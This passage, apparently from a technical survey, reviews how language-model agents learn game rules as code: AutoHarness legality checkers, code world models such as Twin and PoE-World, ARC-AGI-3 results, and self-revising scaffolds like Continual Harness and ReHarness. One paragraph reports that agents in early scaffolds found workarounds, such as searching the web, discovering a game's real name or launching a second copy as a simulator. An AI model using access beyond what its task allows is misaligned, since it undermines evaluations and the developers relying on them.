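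In new test rollouts with ten random seeds per game, every move was legal in all 145 games. This is a strong result, but it measures only whether the code avoids illegal moves. The code could also be ruling out some legal ones. Castling in chess is a likely example, because it depends on whether the king and rook have moved before, which the board diagram doesn't show. If the functions see only that diagram, a proposer that never castles would still score 100%, and a checker that always rejects castling would prevent the model from making a legal move.

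The verifier also did less well when the model proposed the moves. The appendix of *AutoHarness* shows that the combined agent's legal-move rate was below 100% in seven of the 16 one-player games, with a low of 96.6% in the Fifteen Puzzle, although the abstract states that the code prevents all illegal moves in the 145 games. A likely reason is that the model tried kinds of moves that the proposer never made during training, so training never exposed the verifier's mistakes about them.

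The agent still did better with the code than without it. Over 40 matches in each of 16 two-player games, Flash with the verifier won 56.3% of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. It won 64.8% against Flash without the code. The researchers had turned off the games' usual retries, so an illegal move ended the match. The published results don't separate wins by forfeit from wins by better play.

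The playing prompt may have further hurt the unaided models' performance, because it still contained an instruction to choose from the valid moves listed in the game information, although Lou and colleagues had removed such lists from some games.

In the one-player games, Flash averaged a reward of 0.745 with the verifier and 0.673 alone, while Pro averaged 0.707. These differences are small compared with the noise. In Lights Out, Flash's average reward was 0.73 alone and 0.84 with the verifier, but a legality check can't explain that gain because Flash made no illegal moves even without the verifier.

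### Learning a complete policy

For the complete policy, Lou and colleagues changed the training score to include the game's reward $r$, which runs from 0 to 1 and arrives only at the end:

$$H = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{after an illegal move} \\ 0.5 + 0.5\,r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A program that plays legally but earns no reward scores 0.5, and one that earns a reward of 0.6 scores 0.8. The search therefore favours any legal program over one that breaks the rules, and among legal programs, those that play better.

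Across the 16 one-player games, the resulting code earned an average reward of 0.870. GPT-5.2-High, which is GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning, earned 0.844. They tied in eight games and differed in the other eight:

| Game | Policy code | GPT-5.2-High |
|---|---|---|
| Peg Jump | 1.000 | 0.429 |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 0.597 | 0.183 |
| 2048 | 0.912 | 0.745 |
| Bandit | 0.459 | 1.000 |
| Blackjack | 0.410 | 0.480 |
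| Minesweeper | 0.940 | 1.000 |
| Secretary | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Sokoban | 0.850 | 0.867 |

The code's lead over GPT-5.2-High depends on one game, Peg Jump. Without it, GPT-5.2-High would lead by 0.872 to 0.861. About 22% of GPT-5.2-High's moves in Peg Jump were illegal, so its low reward there may be due more to illegal moves than to poor strategy. GPT-5.2-High also played each game only five times, while the code played each 20 times. The code has a much clearer advantage in cost. Running GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning cost about $640, while the finished code costs almost nothing to run.

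### Why legality is easier to learn than strategy

The game responds to each move separately, so 1,000 steps give the search up to 1,000 exact tests of the code, whereas a reward at the end of a game provides only one number for the whole sequence of moves.

In the same 16 one-player games, learning legal moves took 8.5 iterations on average, while learning a complete policy took 89.4. The gap is partly due to the stopping rule. A policy run can continue for up to 256 iterations if it has not reached a perfect score, which is unattainable in Blackjack because no strategy wins every hand.

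Luck makes strategy even harder to learn. In Bandit, where the code fell furthest behind GPT-5.2-High, the player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown random payoffs. A poor strategy can score well in a few lucky runs, and the search may then revise the wrong program. Feedback on legality has no such noise, because the same move in the same position always gets the same response.

In two-player games, the best move also depends on the opponent. Lou and colleagues didn't train complete policies for these games because strong play often requires searching ahead during the match.

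### Whether the agent still had the rules

Lou and colleagues removed the lists of available moves because the code could otherwise have copied its answers from them. They say the agent must deduce legal actions from feedback. However, their appendix shows that they kept the rule descriptions. The refiner's prompt has slots for the game's name, a description of the game and a description of its action space.

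The games' own text also contains rules. Murphy's example from Lines of Action includes the rules for moving and capturing: a piece moves exactly as many squares as there are pieces in its line, may jump over its own side's pieces but not the opponent's, and captures by landing on an enemy piece. The example from the card game Golf explains the scoring and every command and lists the two options available on that turn, so some move hints may have remained. The chess example gives only the board, the player's colour and the move format, but Flash's training already covered chess.

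The published code also contains knowledge from training. The chess code locates the king and tests whether any enemy piece attacks its square. This addresses a mistake that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues observed in Game Arena, where models in check often chose moves that left the king in check. The Minesweeper code assumes that the board has ten mines, with a comment that this is a common setup.

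AutoHarness therefore shows that a model can turn rules it has read or already knows into reliable code, using feedback to fix the errors, but not that it can discover unknown rules. Removing the descriptions and changing the games would be a good test of that. Wendelken said he had considered building a chess-like game whose rules change, but the team didn't do it.

AutoHarness would probably learn the ban on two-square pawn advances easily if training continued. The checker would accept e4, the game would reject it, and the refiner would rewrite both functions. If training had already ended, nothing would update the checker, and the agent could lose on its first move. A rule that added a new legal move would be harder to learn, because the old checker would reject the move before it reached the game, and the agent would never receive the feedback that could correct the checker.

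### What people still supplied

In the checklist's terms, the agent learned the code inside two functions. People supplied the function signatures, the text observations, the rule descriptions, the rewards, and the search procedure with its constants. They also supplied a game that restarts after every mistake, which training needs because the agent learns by making illegal moves. Lou and colleagues trained the agent separately for each game and hope to build a library of reusable code later.

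People also design the rejection signal. TextArena reports illegal moves clearly, but other environments may not. ALFWorld, the text game about household chores, responds to any command it can't carry out with "Nothing happens." *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (2026) describes an agent that learns rules from accepted and rejected actions, and its designers first had to define what counts as a rejection in each environment. For WebShop, a simulated online shop, they wrote code that turns every invalid operation into the same message.

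Many developers show the agent its legal actions so that it doesn't have to learn them. The language-model baseline in *Think Once, Act Fast* (2026), for instance, receives the exact list on every turn of a text game. But an agent can still choose illegal actions when it has the list. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), an agent in ALFWorld chose a correctly formatted action that wasn't on its list on 11.8% of its turns. If the environment supplies a reliable list, a line of hand-written code would catch these errors by checking each action against it, without any learning.

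For applications outside games, Wendelken advises finding the model's most common failure, measuring it, and having the model write code that prevents it. This suits a web form that rejects invalid dates, because the form responds at once and a rejected entry does no harm. A payment system is a poor fit, because it may accept a transfer to the wrong person without reporting an error.

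## Learning a predictive model of the rules

To plan ahead, an agent needs a rule model, not just a legality check. A rule model is a program or network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. MuZero learned its rule model as a neural network, which took an enormous amount of play. A language model can instead write the rule model as code, sometimes after a few dozen observations.

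Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Twin*, define the task precisely. The agent keeps a log $\mathcal{D}$ of transitions, each consisting of a state $s$, an action $a$ and the state $s'$ that followed. It needs a program $\hat T$ that reproduces all of them:

$$\hat T(s,a) = s' \quad \text{for every } (s,a,s') \in \mathcal{D}$$

It also needs a function $\hat R$ that returns 1 for a winning state. A planner then searches for actions $a_1,\dots,a_k$ that lead from the current state $s_0$ to a win according to the program:

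$$s_i = \hat T(s_{i-1}, a_i), \qquad \hat R(s_k) = 1$$

The search uses no moves in the real game. It also needs no calls to the language model because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the model has built a simulation and doesn't have to predict each step itself.

The program has to correctly predict transitions that the agent hasn't seen, and testing it against the log can't show whether it does. A table that lists every observed transition and predicts "no change" for everything else would pass that test but be useless for planning.

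### A small game with a hidden rule

Consider a game on a grid with five columns and three rows, where positions are given as (column, row) from the top left. The player starts at (1,1), with a wall at (3,1) and a star at (5,1). To keep the example short, suppose the agent knows that reaching the star wins the game and which direction each key stands for, but not how far a key press moves the player.

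The agent presses Right twice. The first press moves the player to (2,1), next to the wall, and the second leaves it there. Two programs fit both observations. In the "step" program, each key press moves the player one cell unless something is in the way. In the "slide" program, the player keeps moving until a wall or the edge stops it.

| Next key, from (2,1) | Step program predicts | Slide program predicts |
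|---|---|---|
| Left | (1,1) | (1,1) |
| Right | No change | No change |
| Up | No change | No change |
| Down | (2,2) | (2,3) |

The agent can tell the programs apart only by trying Down. This adds no moves, since both programs' shortest plans begin with it: Down, Right, Right, Right, Up for the step program, and Down, Right, Up for the slide program. If the player lands on (2,3), the step program is wrong and the agent can finish in two more moves. The slide program could still be wrong about something the agent hasn't tried, such as whether the player would slide past a star in the middle of a row.

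### From supplied rules to inferred rules

Researchers in general game playing, a field with competitions since 2005, gave their programs the complete rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language, so the programs only had to work out how to play it well and did not have to infer the rules.

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built an agent, EMPA, that infers the rules from play. It uses Bayesian inference to judge which possible rules best explain what it has seen. It starts with priors about objects, physics, agents and goals, modelled on those people have from infancy, and chooses actions that would reveal what causes what. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, object that EMPA and similar systems wrote their rules in restricted languages and did well on benchmarks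 designed together with those languages. A general language such as Python removes the restriction, but it allows far too many programs to search without guidance. Language models make the search practical because they tend to propose sensible programs first.

### Repairing one program from its failures

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) introduced the basic method in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*. WorldCoder builds its Python program from its own interactions with the environment rather than from a written description of the rules.

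An appendix to *CASSANDRA* (2026) describes the procedure. The agent first acts at random until it has collected enough transitions. The language model then writes a transition function and a reward function, using the same search over program versions that AutoHarness later used for legality checks. If a later observation contradicts the program, the model receives one failing transition and revises the code. In most environments, the planner is a breadth-first search, which tries all plans of one action, then all plans of two, and so on. In ALFWorld, it is a Monte Carlo tree search guided by a hand-written heuristic.

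WorldCoder also has to decide where to explore before it has seen any reward. Suppose the agent in the grid game doesn't know that the star wins. A program in which nothing ever wins fits the log but gives the agent no reason to move. WorldCoder therefore requires optimism, which means the program must both fit the log and let the planner reach a reward. A program in which the star wins meets both conditions, and the agent can find out whether it is right by carrying out the plan.

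Tang, Key and Ellis found that, in grid worlds and task-planning problems, WorldCoder needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning and less computation than ReAct-style agents. It could also adapt to a new environment by editing its code. But it assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and it has to fit everything it learns into one program.

### Combining many small programs

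A single program proved too limited for the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player climbs ladders and avoids skulls to reach a key. When Piriyakulkij and colleagues tried WorldCoder on it, the resulting program had fewer than 100 lines, let the player fly around the map and included bullets that don't exist in the game.

Their own system, PoE-World, has the language model write hundreds of small programs, or "experts", each covering one regularity. One might state that touching a skull kills the player. The system turns each expert's prediction into a probability distribution $p_i$ over the next observation $o_{t+1}$ and combines them:

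$$p(o_{t+1} \mid \text{history}) \propto \prod_i p_i(o_{t+1} \mid \text{history})^{\theta_i}$$

The system sets the weights $\theta_i$ by fitting the combined predictions to the observed play, and it deletes experts whose weight falls below 0.01. A bad expert can therefore lose influence without anyone rewriting the rest of the model. For example, suppose one expert with weight 1 gives an 80% chance that the player moves left and 20% that it stays put. Another, with weight 2, accounts for a wall and gives 10% and 90%. Raising each probability to the power of its expert's weight and multiplying gives $0.8 \times 0.1^2 = 0.008$ for moving left and $0.2 \times 0.9^2 = 0.162$ for staying put. After normalization, the combined model gives about a 95% chance that the player stays put.

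PoE-World learned how objects move without being given written rules, but it did not learn to recognise objects or choose its own goals. The researchers supplied a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, labels for the objects, their positions from the game's memory, and code that detects when two objects touch. They also set the planner's goal, which was to touch a particular object, such as the key.

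PoE-World was the only system tested that collected the key, both in the original level and in a rearranged one for which it had no demonstration. The reinforcement-learning system PPO failed even after 20 million steps. PoE-World's planner was unreliable, however, succeeding in five of nine attempts on the original level. In Pong, where the worst possible score is −21, PoE-World averaged −12.3, WorldCoder −17.0 and random play −20.7. PPO reached +17.0 after 20 million steps.

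In Montezuma's Revenge, the model exactly predicted only 31% of next observations. It also had constraints that ruled out impossible positions, such as a player hanging beside a rope instead of on it. Without these constraints, accuracy barely changed (30%), but only two of nine plans succeeded. Average prediction accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a model is good enough for planning.

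### Starting from written rules

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave the language model a written description of each game's rules, along with records of five games played at random. The paper comes from Google DeepMind and shares several authors with AutoHarness.

Gemini 2.5 Pro uses the description to write functions for legal moves, transitions, observations and rewards. Every step in the five recorded games becomes an automatic test. If the code fails one, Gemini receives the error and writes a new version, either in one continuing conversation or through a tree search like the one in AutoHarness. During play, Monte Carlo tree search runs 1,000 simulations in the finished program before each move.

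Games with hidden cards require another function, which uses the player's observations to guess what the player can't see. In "open deck" training, the records reveal everyone's cards afterwards. In "closed deck" training they never do, so the tests can check only whether the guessed history would have produced the player's actual observations.

In nine of ten games, the agent beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which played directly from the same rules and records. The researchers had invented four of the ten games. In the five games without hidden information, the agent played about as well as the same search did with the game's real code. The clear failure was in gin rummy, which has complicated scoring. After 500 model calls, the program still got at least a fifth of new transitions wrong. Even so, the agent beat Gemini at gin rummy, mainly because Gemini often forfeited by failing to give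 a valid move.

These results show that a language model can translate rules into code accurately enough for planning, but not that it could have found the rules itself. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) tested this by leaving one rule out of the description. Models from the GPT-5.4 family encoded the rules they were given but never recovered the missing one, even from examples chosen to show it, and adding more examples didn't help.

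### Withholding both the rules and the goal

Recent agents for ARC-AGI-3 have done better with even less information. In Twin, a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol sees only the grid and the available actions. Its program starts out predicting that nothing ever changes. From there, Twin repeats a loop:

1. It replays the whole log through the program. If any cell of any predicted grid is wrong, the agent must repair the code before it can act again.
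2. It searches the program for the shortest route to a winning state.
3. If it finds none, it looks for reachable states that might count as progress, for instance because a colour disappears, and writes a tentative goal based on one of them.
4. It carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as the result differs from the prediction.

If the player reaches the tentative goal and the level doesn't end, Twin rejects that goal. If a result along the way differs from the prediction, the program's version of the rules is wrong, and the goal remains untested.

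Twin scored 93.3 on the 25 public games and completed 179 of 183 levels. The same coding agent without the loop scored 61.1. Skoutnev and colleagues also compare Twin with the model playing directly, which scored 7.8, but that score comes from the semi-private games, so 61.1 is the fairer baseline. Twin's first guess at the goal was right on 156 of the completed levels.

Skoutnev and colleagues tested whether the final programs could predict transitions missing from their logs, using 20,790 state-action pairs that the agent had never tried. The programs predicted 70.1% of the resulting grids exactly, with accuracy ranging from 9.9% in one game to 98.8% in another. A table of past transitions could not have made these predictions. The programs were still far from complete, but a plan needs correct predictions only for the steps it includes.

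| System | Written rules? | Goal | Other help from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCoder | No | Learned from rewards | A search heuristic in ALFWorld |
| PoE-World | No | Supplied | Demonstration, labelled objects, contact detection |
| Code World Models | Yes | In the rules | Function names; other players' cards in open-deck training |
| Twin | No | Inferred | The loop, five signs of progress, search limits |

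It is hard to say why Twin could infer rules when Aguilar Martín's models couldn't. Twin used a stronger model, chose its own experiments and could keep repairing its program, while those models usually had at most five rounds of repair. The games also differed, and the rule those models missed rarely came into play.

Familiarity with the games could explain some of Twin's success. Skoutnev and colleagues argue that the public games appeared in March 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ended in February. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, is more cautious because OpenAI released the model after the games were public, and the games could have appeared in its later training or evaluation.

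### Whether the agent needs an explicit program

Rodionov's earlier paper, *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), described an agent that wrote a rule model, checked it against past observations, simplified it and planned with it. The follow-up tested how much each requirement contributed. All four versions of the agent could run Python, but the simplest had to maintain only a written description of the game.

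| Model and reasoning effort | Written description | Executable model | With simplification | With simplification and replay checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring an executable model by itself had mixed results. It raised GPT-5.4's score by four points at extra high effort and made little difference at high effort, but it lowered GPT-5.5's score at both levels. The version with replay checks always scored highest, but it used roughly two to three times as many tokens, weighted by price, as the version with the written description. It also came with ready-made templates and checking programs, so the checks may not account for its whole advantage. Each version played each game only once, so the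 smaller differences could be due to chance.

With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the agent with only a written description completed all 183 public levels, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. A strong model can evidently complete these games without a required rule model. It may still write temporary programs when they are useful, which the experiment didn't prevent.

### What agents built without being told to

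*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent a complete log of its observations and actions, tools for searching the log, and a prompt of about 30 lines. Agents often wrote a model of the rules without being asked to. In the game m0r0, where the player moves two blocks through a maze at once, the agent wrote transition functions, extended them as later levels introduced switches, and used breadth-first search to find routes of more than 50 actions. It scored 100% in all five runs, while the same agent without the log averaged 34.2%. Another agent wrote a script that replayed every logged action through its simulator and used the errors to correct a rule.

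GPT-5.5 scored much higher when it could run code. Across the 25 games, it scored 23.1% when it could only read the log, 27.2% with text search and 38.3% with Python.

GPT-6 Astra also built its own tools in PRO-LONG. ARC Prize describes Astra's work on tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra began with `maze_solver.py`, added the combat rules in `combat_solver.py` and modelled the patrols in `patrol_solver.py`. A fourth program, `sync_state.py`, compared the predictions with what happened. For some games, Astra wrote a small software library.

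When Astra had to rely on notes, it developed a compact notation instead. In one game with extending arms, it wrote `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` as an ordered plan for the arms of colours 8 and 10. It also recorded which screen coordinates operated each control, and in another game it tracked the turn number and the direction the player was facing. ARC Prize calls this a symbolic model of the game. The notation is more precise than ordinary prose and people can read it, but a computer can't run it, so Astra still had to work out the consequences of each move itself.

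Much smaller models can use code this way too. Tufa Labs won first place in the competition's first milestone prize with The Duck, which runs the open model Qwen 3.6 27B on local hardware. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), The Duck turns the game state into Python variables. The model can then inspect them, run code, act and look at the result. It can view the board as an image or text, or zoom in on a region. Unlike PRO-LONG, The Duck discards its oldest messages to make room for new ones.

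Tufa Labs reported that hand-made tools hurt performance, and attributed its progress to better base models and the use of images. This fits the GPT-5.5 results in the table above, where requiring a particular kind of program worked worse than letting the model choose. The second- and third-placed entries had the model pick actions directly without writing code, so a rule model wasn't needed to win a prize.

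An agent with this much freedom may learn the rules in ways the developer did not intend. In early versions of Rodionov's scaffold, agents could discover a game's real name, search the web or start a second copy of the game to use as a simulator. A program that predicts every move is evidence of learning from feedback only if the developer has blocked these workarounds.

### How rule models fail

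**Too little exploration.** Random play may never trigger a rule that is important in games between good players. Aguilar Martín built a small war game in which the material each side has left can decide the result if the game reaches its move limit. This rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent planners. A program without the rule passed every test on the sampled games and was correct on at least 98% of the states that came up in planning. But it scored 40.4% against an opponent using the true rules, compared with the 49.5% expected in an equal match.

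If the sampled games are independent, the expected loss from an untested rule is

$$\text{danger} = c\,(1-p)^N$$

where $c$ is the cost of not knowing the rule, $p$ is the chance that a random game triggers it, and $N$ is the number of games sampled. Here $c$ is about 0.09. With $p = 0.025$, five random games would all miss the rule 88% of the time, and a hundred would miss it 8% of the time.

If an agent predicts well but plays badly, its program may be missing a rule. Testing the program on positions that the planner reaches can expose the error, though the model may still fail to infer the missing rule.

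An agent can also stop exploring because it has settled on a wrong idea. One of Rodionov's agents spent 1,008 actions on the first level of a game, which people finish in about 61. He later added a prompt for struggling agents to identify evidence they had overlooked. The score rose from 74.8 to 82.0, but he had also made the game program faster, which may have contributed.

**Hidden state.** If the same action in the same visible state has different results, something the agent can't see may be affecting the outcome. Twin's worst game, sc25, has a hidden countdown. Twin spent 647 of its 701 actions in that game on one level and scored 32.7, while the same coding agent without Twin's loop reached 44.8 by trial and error. A program that can use the game's history, as in PoE-World, can solve this problem if the history contains the missing information.

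A program can also make wrong guesses about hidden information and still pass its tests. In Beacon, a game Aguilar Martín designed for this purpose, a faulty guessing function passed all 8,156 checks from random play and then lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with one played by a competent planner exposed the fault.

**Randomness** produces the same contradictory observations. To tell the two apart, the agent can restart the game and repeat the same actions. A countdown will usually run the same way again, while a dice roll may not. No deterministic program can reproduce a log in which identical situations turn out differently, so an agent whose program must reproduce the log perfectly may keep adding special cases that explain nothing. PoE-World avoids this by predicting probabilities. Lehrach and colleagues treat chance as an extra player whose moves are the dice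 rolls and card draws.

When an agent's predictions keep coming true but the level doesn't end, it probably **doesn't know the goal**. In sp80, Twin predicted 92.3% of transitions correctly but never found out how to win the sixth level. Goals are harder to learn than transitions because every action provides evidence about the rules, while only a completed level confirms a goal. *OPINE-World* (2026), a similar system, waits for the first completed level before it writes a goal. Twin guesses earlier, which can save actions, but OPINE-World finished both games that Twin didn't.

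**A planner can exploit errors** in a program that is mostly right. It searches for the best outcome the program allows, so it tends to find the mistakes that make winning look easy. If the program lets the player fly, as WorldCoder's did in Montezuma's Revenge, the shortest plan is to fly straight to the key. A plan is suspect if it is surprisingly short or depends on an effect the agent has never observed.

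Twin stops at the first wrong prediction, which limits the damage to one action. The program failed to predict the results of about a fifth of Twin's actions, but Twin still finished most games in fewer moves than people need. This approach works in a puzzle where the player can recover from a wrong move, but not where a mistake is irreversible.

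## Revising prompts, memory and skills during play

An agent that can repair its rule model while it plays can revise its other module contents in the same way, including its prompt, notes and stored routines. This is harder without restarting. AutoHarness began a new game after every illegal move, and Reflexion retried the tasks it had failed, but an agent partway through a long Pokémon run has to make its changes and continue from its current point in the game.

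### Voyager's skill library

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early agent of this kind for Minecraft, an open-ended game about gathering materials and making tools. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's surroundings and possessions, then writes a program to carry it out. If the program fails, GPT-4 uses the game's messages and any error from the code to try again. In one case, it switched to crafting a wooden axe after an error showed that the "acacia axe" it had tried to craft doesn't exist.

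A second GPT-4 call checks whether the task is complete. If so, Voyager saves the program as a skill that the agent can call again. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moves on to another task. For each new task, the scaffold adds the five skills with the most relevant descriptions to the prompt, so new skills can build on old ones.

Wang and colleagues tested the library by emptying the agent's inventory, moving the agent to a new world and giving it four new tasks, with three attempts at each.

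| Task | Rounds of prompting with the library | Rounds without it |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (one attempt failed) |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

The library made the agent faster on every task, but the agent still succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without it. The skills therefore mostly saved the agent from writing similar programs again.

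Wang and colleagues also made the feedback unusually helpful. They wrote the basic commands so that an agent that fails to craft an iron chestplate learns how many more ingots it needs. Voyager checks a skill before saving it, but its loop has no step for revisiting a saved skill that later causes problems.

### Four editable parts and a Refiner

Continual Harness, the self-revising scaffold from Karten and colleagues, does go back. It has four editable parts: the system prompt $p$, the sub-agents $\mathcal{G}$, the skills $\mathcal{K}$ and the memory $\mathcal{M}$. A sub-agent is a separate call to the model with its own instructions and context, which handles a subtask of several steps. At each step $t$, the frozen model $\pi$ chooses an action $a_t$ from the current observation $o_t$ and the current state of the four parts:

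$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, z_t), \qquad z_t = (p_t, \mathcal{G}_t, \mathcal{K}_t, \mathcal{M}_t)$$

The prompt also includes recent events. Older events can influence play only through what the agent has written into $z_t$.

While playing, the model can create, change or delete sub-agents, skills and memories. At fixed intervals, a separate model call, the Refiner, rereads the raw record of play, looks for failures and makes four passes, one for each part. The game then continues from the same position with the revised parts.

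In an invented example, an agent playing Pokémon has a skill called `go_to`, which plans a route across the text map and presses the buttons. The skill treats every tile that isn't a wall as walkable. There is a ledge north of the player, which characters can jump down but not climb. The skill plans a route over the ledge and presses Up. The player doesn't move, so the skill plans the same route again.

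When the Refiner next runs, it finds 30 presses of Up in the record with no change of position. Its four passes could make these changes:

| Part | What it holds | Change after the loop |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Strategy, current hypotheses, known failures | "If two presses don't move you, stop and inspect the next tile" |
| Sub-agents | Helpers for longer subtasks | None needed |
| Skills | Python routines that return actions or calculations | `go_to` now records a tile that blocks it and plans around that tile |
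| Memory | Facts and possible rules | "The tile north of the sign can't be entered from below" |

The next time the agent calls `go_to`, it walks around the ledge. The repair to the skill matters most, because the note and the new line in the prompt help only if the model uses them.

In the ARC-AGI-3 game lp85, the Refiner wrote most of the early memory entries, which suggests the agent learned the rules mainly by rereading its record. In cn04, the Refiner turned a partial rule from the early levels into a precise one that the agent reused later.

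### Results in Pokémon and ARC-AGI-3

In Pokémon Emerald, Continual Harness with Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 100% of the milestones at a median cost of $130, while the minimal scaffold without self-revision reached 98% at $215. The milestones cover only the early and middle parts of the game, and the minimal scaffold had almost no room for improvement, so the clearer benefit is the 40% lower cost.

The public ARC-AGI-3 games leave more room for improvement. Karten and colleagues used them to compare Continual Harness with a scaffold based on Hermes, an agent that can also save skills and memories. Both used Gemini 3.1 Pro and received the same information about each game.

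| | Continual Harness | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 20.54% | 8.25% |
| Total cost | $774 | $5,674 |
| Levels completed | 64 | 70 |
| Average actions on completed levels, relative to the human baseline | 1.48 times | 15.30 times |
| When a game stops | Over 5 times the baseline on one level, 5,000 actions in total, or $100 | 10,000 actions |

Continual Harness scored higher despite completing fewer levels because the benchmark squares the ratio of human actions to the agent's. A level completed in 1.48 times as many actions as the human baseline earns $(1/1.48)^2$, or about 46%. At 15.30 times the baseline, it earns 0.4%. Hermes can't have been that slow on every level, or its total would have been below 0.5%. It must have earned most of its points on faster levels, with some extremely slow ones raising its average.

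The unequal stopping limits exaggerate some of these differences. Continual Harness abandoned any game in which a level took more than five times the baseline, which saved money and kept its average number of actions low. Hermes could keep trying, so it had more chances to complete levels. But the limits can't explain Continual Harness's lead in score, since stopping Hermes earlier could only have lowered Hermes's total.

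Karten and colleagues credit the lead largely to reusable skills, which produced 62% of Continual Harness's actions. Hermes made 18,717 tool calls, 86% of which ran code, but only about 13 calls saved a skill or a memory. It repeatedly wrote search programs and grid parsers and then discarded them.

The explanation is plausible, but Karten and colleagues didn't test it by switching off the skills or the Refiner. An agent that has worked out a game's rules can easily automate its moves, so heavy use of skills may partly result from understanding the game. They also changed the scaffold for ARC-AGI-3 so that the model kept its reasoning while it edited its skills and notes. OpenAI's experiment with retained reasoning on the same games suggests that this change could have a large effect.

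Twin later scored far higher on these games with a stronger model, so 20.54% is no longer impressive in itself. The comparison with Hermes is still useful because both systems used the same model.

### False rules stored as facts

If the Refiner had written "The way north is closed until later in the story" in its note about the ledge, the agent would have stopped trying to go north and never seen the evidence that could correct the note. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that misleading evidence can corrupt their agent's beliefs about a game, and that the Refiner needs better ways to check evidence.

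They partly address this by giving each memory a confidence level from 1 to 5. Level 1 is an untested guess, 3 an unverified inference, 4 a rule confirmed once and 5 a rule confirmed repeatedly. This helps only if the levels are accurate, and a language model can overrate its own guess if it assigns the level. In Hypothetical Minds, ordinary code instead raised or lowered a hypothesis's value after each prediction.

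*Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (Xiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of such overrating. An agent answered questions about an unfamiliar database that had several price columns. Early on, it calculated a median of 20.92 from the column `prc_usd`, when the correct answer was 21.99. It concluded that the right column was `prc`, with values divided by 100, and recorded this among its strongest conclusions without ever checking it.

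The lesson stayed in memory when the benchmark added a third column, `prc_v2`, to the database after the 20th question. On question 23, the agent compared only the two columns named in the lesson and answered 1035 instead of 1049.

Xiao and colleagues' system, ReHarness, then revised the lesson. The new version states that the agent never checked which column was right and tells it to list every column that might contain prices. Two questions later, the agent checked all three columns and answered correctly.

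ReHarness follows the same procedure after every task. The scaffold retrieves the five most relevant lessons $R_i$ from memory, and the agent attempts the task. A revision agent $\pi_R$ then reviews each lesson that was retrieved:

$$R_i' = \pi_R(R_i, \tau_i;\, \tau_t)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the record of the task that produced the lesson, and $\tau_t$ is the record of the task just finished. The new record can show what the lesson overlooked or overstated, but anything added to the lesson must come from the old record. Without this restriction, the revised lesson could present evidence that the agent found later as if it came from the old task. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the revised lessons and judged that the original records supported more than 95% of their claims.

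Xiao and colleagues tested ReHarness with three models on 16 kinds of task, including shopping, writing and repairing code. They measured how much of the gap between an agent without memory and a perfect score each method closed:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{method}} - r_{\text{no memory}}}{r_{\text{max}} - r_{\text{no memory}}}$$

| What the agent carries forward | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Lessons, revised after use (ReHarness) | 0.240 |
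| The five most relevant past records, unedited | 0.168 |
| All past records, unedited | 0.164 |
| Short extracted facts (Mem0) | 0.131 |
| A single edited list of lessons (ACE) | 0.043 |
| Lessons, never revised (ReasoningBank) | 0.034 |

Most methods that condensed experience into lessons did worse than showing the model the unedited history. ReHarness did better because of its revision step. On one of the three benchmarks, with Claude Opus 4.8, its gain was 0.217 with that step and 0.144 without it, compared with 0.191 for the complete unedited history.

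The revisions also cost money. One run of that benchmark cost about $254 with ReHarness, $314 with the full history and $85 with the five most relevant records. A developer with a limited budget might reasonably choose to use just the five records.

ReHarness works poorly when luck strongly affects the result. In poker, a good decision can lose a hand, and the revision agent may then wrongly change a sound lesson. With GPT-5.5, ReHarness gained 0.016 in poker, while the agent with the full history gained 0.421. Xiao and colleagues suggest that unedited records work better here because the model can reinterpret them at every hand.

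Xiao and colleagues' method also can't correct a false lesson until it comes up again, so the lesson will often do some damage first. In the database example, it led to one wrong answer.

An agent can avoid some of these errors by keeping the original evidence and looking it up when needed. The model can still misread the evidence, but its mistakes don't overwrite it. Strands Agents reports 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with a scaffold based on PRO-LONG's searchable log. PRO-LONG reports that retrieving only the relevant parts of the log used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two specialised scaffolds with similar scores.

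### Updates that break what worked

A revision that fixes one problem can cause another. In the ledge example, the repaired `go_to` avoids any tile that has blocked it, whichever direction the player comes from. But the player can jump down the ledge from above, so the next time the agent travels south, the skill will avoid a shortcut that used to work. If there is no other way down, it will find no route.

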